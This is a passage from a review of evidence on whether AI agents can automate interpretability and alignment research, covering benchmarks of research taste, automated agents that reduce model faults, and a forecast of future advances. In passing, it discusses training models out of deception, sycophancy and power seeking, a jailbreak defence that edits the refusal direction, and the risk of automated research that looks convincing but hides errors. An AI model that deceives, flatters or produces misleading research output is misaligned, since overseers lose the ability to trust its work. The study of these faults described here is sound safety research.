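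In one of the system's main results, its agents traced stating a fact and reporting what a person believes about it to different attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model. Models can confuse these tasks. A model that otherwise answers correctly that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey may get it wrong after reading that James thinks it is in Los Angeles, or may say New Jersey when asked what James thinks. Disabling one head cut accuracy on the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71 percent. Disabling three others cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100 percent.

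The task resembles the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children, but a resemblance is only grade-six evidence of borrowing. The agents found the heads by ranking them with a standard statistical measure and disabling the top ones. People had already brought these tools into the field or invented them there, so the result is closer to the discovery of induction heads than to a borrowing from another field. Clear cases of an AI system bringing a new method into interpretability from another discipline are still hard to find.

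### From a topic to a concrete idea

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether AI agents propose the research that people go on to do. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers from 2026. Human papers don't match one another perfectly, so the researchers used how well the 2026 papers matched each other as the human level. The agents reached about 26 percent of that level for the works they cited and 18 percent for their ideas.

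The agents often chose the same problems as people, for similar reasons, but much less often the same approach or research plan. Neither more information about the field nor populations of agents up to 17 times larger did much to close the gap. This matters for advances borrowed from other fields because the problem is usually already well known. Interpretability researchers knew that polysemantic neurons were a problem, and the hard part was connecting them with sparse coding.

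Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which, to check whether a poor match meant that the agents had good ideas nobody else had thought of. The experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also reports that ideas from language models cover a much narrower range of types than human ideas.

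"IdeaTaste" is a weaker test of borrowing from other fields than of research in general. It built each collection from papers that cite one of about 20 landmark works in the area, plus works that at least two of those papers cite. The agents could look up and cite only works in the collection, so they could not use a source that nobody in the area had ever cited. New borrowings often need such a source.

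### Judging which ideas are worth trying

A system that produces thousands of candidates needs a way to choose which to test first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

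Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. None of the other models was clearly better than chance, including some of the latest at the time, such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so newer models were not reliably better.

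Reversing the order of the two proposals in a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

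The benchmark is a limited measure of judgment. With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed just 53 percent of the time. Because nobody carried out the proposals, a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right.

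In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a different standard. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, models rated unsound ideas as sound. A filter with that fault passes many bad candidates, which is the damaging kind of error in the example of 1,000 imports.

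Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human's score with 2.3 times less compute for experiments (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

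These results suggest that AI could speed up a borrowing most after someone has proposed it. A person might suggest that a theorem from statistics applies to attention heads, and an agent could work out the details and test them in a day. Current models are less reliable at proposing what to borrow.

### Research with a score to improve

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a small open model and one of ten faults to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents started from a survey of earlier methods. Then, for up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

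For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over several benchmarks, and this mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

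The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

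The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates their performance. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage. In an earlier project, nine agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. Anthropic reported that after 800 combined hours and about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 percent of the gap between that approach and training on correct labels.

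The agents that Chen and colleagues studied drew mostly on nearby work. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used one family of standard techniques. For jailbreaks, however, the agents combined ordinary safety training with an interpretability method that edits the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. Under the rules of the count, almost none of these methods would be imports.

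When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the novelty score of the agents' winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A similar rule that rewarded ideas from distant fields would be an easy way to test the optimistic argument.

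Interpretability is less suited to this kind of automation because it has few scores worth maximizing. Sparse autoencoders can score well even on random networks, so an agent told to raise such a score might succeed without learning anything about the model. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate tasks that have a number to improve but still have to decide which numbers matter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which automated research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

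### Agents that study networks

Several groups have built agents that do interpretability research. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) explains known features and searches for new ones. Other agents choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and causal tracing in response to a user's question. They use methods that people borrowed from other fields years earlier, along with methods invented within interpretability. Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools have not clearly made such agents more effective, and that some agents work only by observing a model's behavior.

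Discoveries like the logit lens depend on noticing that a result is odd and working out why. The evidence on whether AI agents can do this is mixed. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested often misread their measurements, but they could design comparisons to rule out false leads.

It is also hard to tell when an agent has explained something correctly. Researchers often compare its explanation with a published human one, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that apparent agreement can hide serious problems with the evaluation. The paper proposes checking whether parts of a network can replace one another, which requires no human explanation. Such a test could give agents a better score to work toward.

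### A conditional forecast

The effect of automating interpretability research depends on what share of advances are borrowed from other fields and how much AI shortens the time each borrowing takes. Fifteen of the sixteen advances in the main count appeared from 2014 to 2026, or about 1.2 a year. At that rate, there would be about five more from 2027 to 2030.

Let R be the yearly rate of advances, s the share that are imports, and L their average opportunity lag. If new ideas become usable at a steady rate, then sRL of them are waiting at any time. Ten imports a year with a five-year wait, for example, would mean 50 ideas in the queue. If AI removes a fraction r of the wait, that fraction of the queue arrives early:

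advances from 2027 to 2030 = 4R + r × sRL

The eleven strict imports took 5.4 years on average. With s at 69 percent and r at 35 percent, the forecast is 4.8 + 0.35 × 0.69 × 1.2 × 5.4, or 6.4 advances.

| Share of imports | AI removes none of the lag | 35% | 70% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (methods in the review) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 44% (low end of the main interval) | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
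| 69% (main count) | 4.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| 86% (high end of the main interval) | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 10.4 |

By a rough estimate, better knowledge of other fields could remove 35 percent of the lag for imports. The two native inventions were delayed by 3.5 years on average, even though there was no outside source to find. If imports would have needed those 3.5 years anyway, unfamiliarity with other fields explains only the remaining 1.9 of their 5.4 years. To remove more of the lag, AI would also have to speed up the experiments.

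A shorter lag raises the rate of imports only until the backlog of ideas clears, because it doesn't increase the number of ideas available to borrow. Faster discovery by direct study would keep adding advances for as long as it lasted. If AI doubled the rate of advances that are not imports, it would add about 1.5 advances by the end of 2030 at an import share of 69 percent, roughly the same as removing 35 percent of the lag. At a share of 27 percent, it would add 3.5, compared with 0.6 from the shorter lag. Unless the import share is high, forecasters should therefore pay more attention to how well agents run and interpret experiments than to how much they have read.

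The weakest assumption is that the supply of ideas is steady, since many ideas became usable together when deep image networks and transformers appeared. The average lag is probably also too low, because the count leaves out ideas that haven't been borrowed yet. If the average were 10 years instead of 5.4, the forecast would rise from 6.4 to 7.7. Chance alone would make a four-year total vary by about two in either direction, so even in 2030 it would be hard to tell from the number of advances whether AI had shortened the lag.
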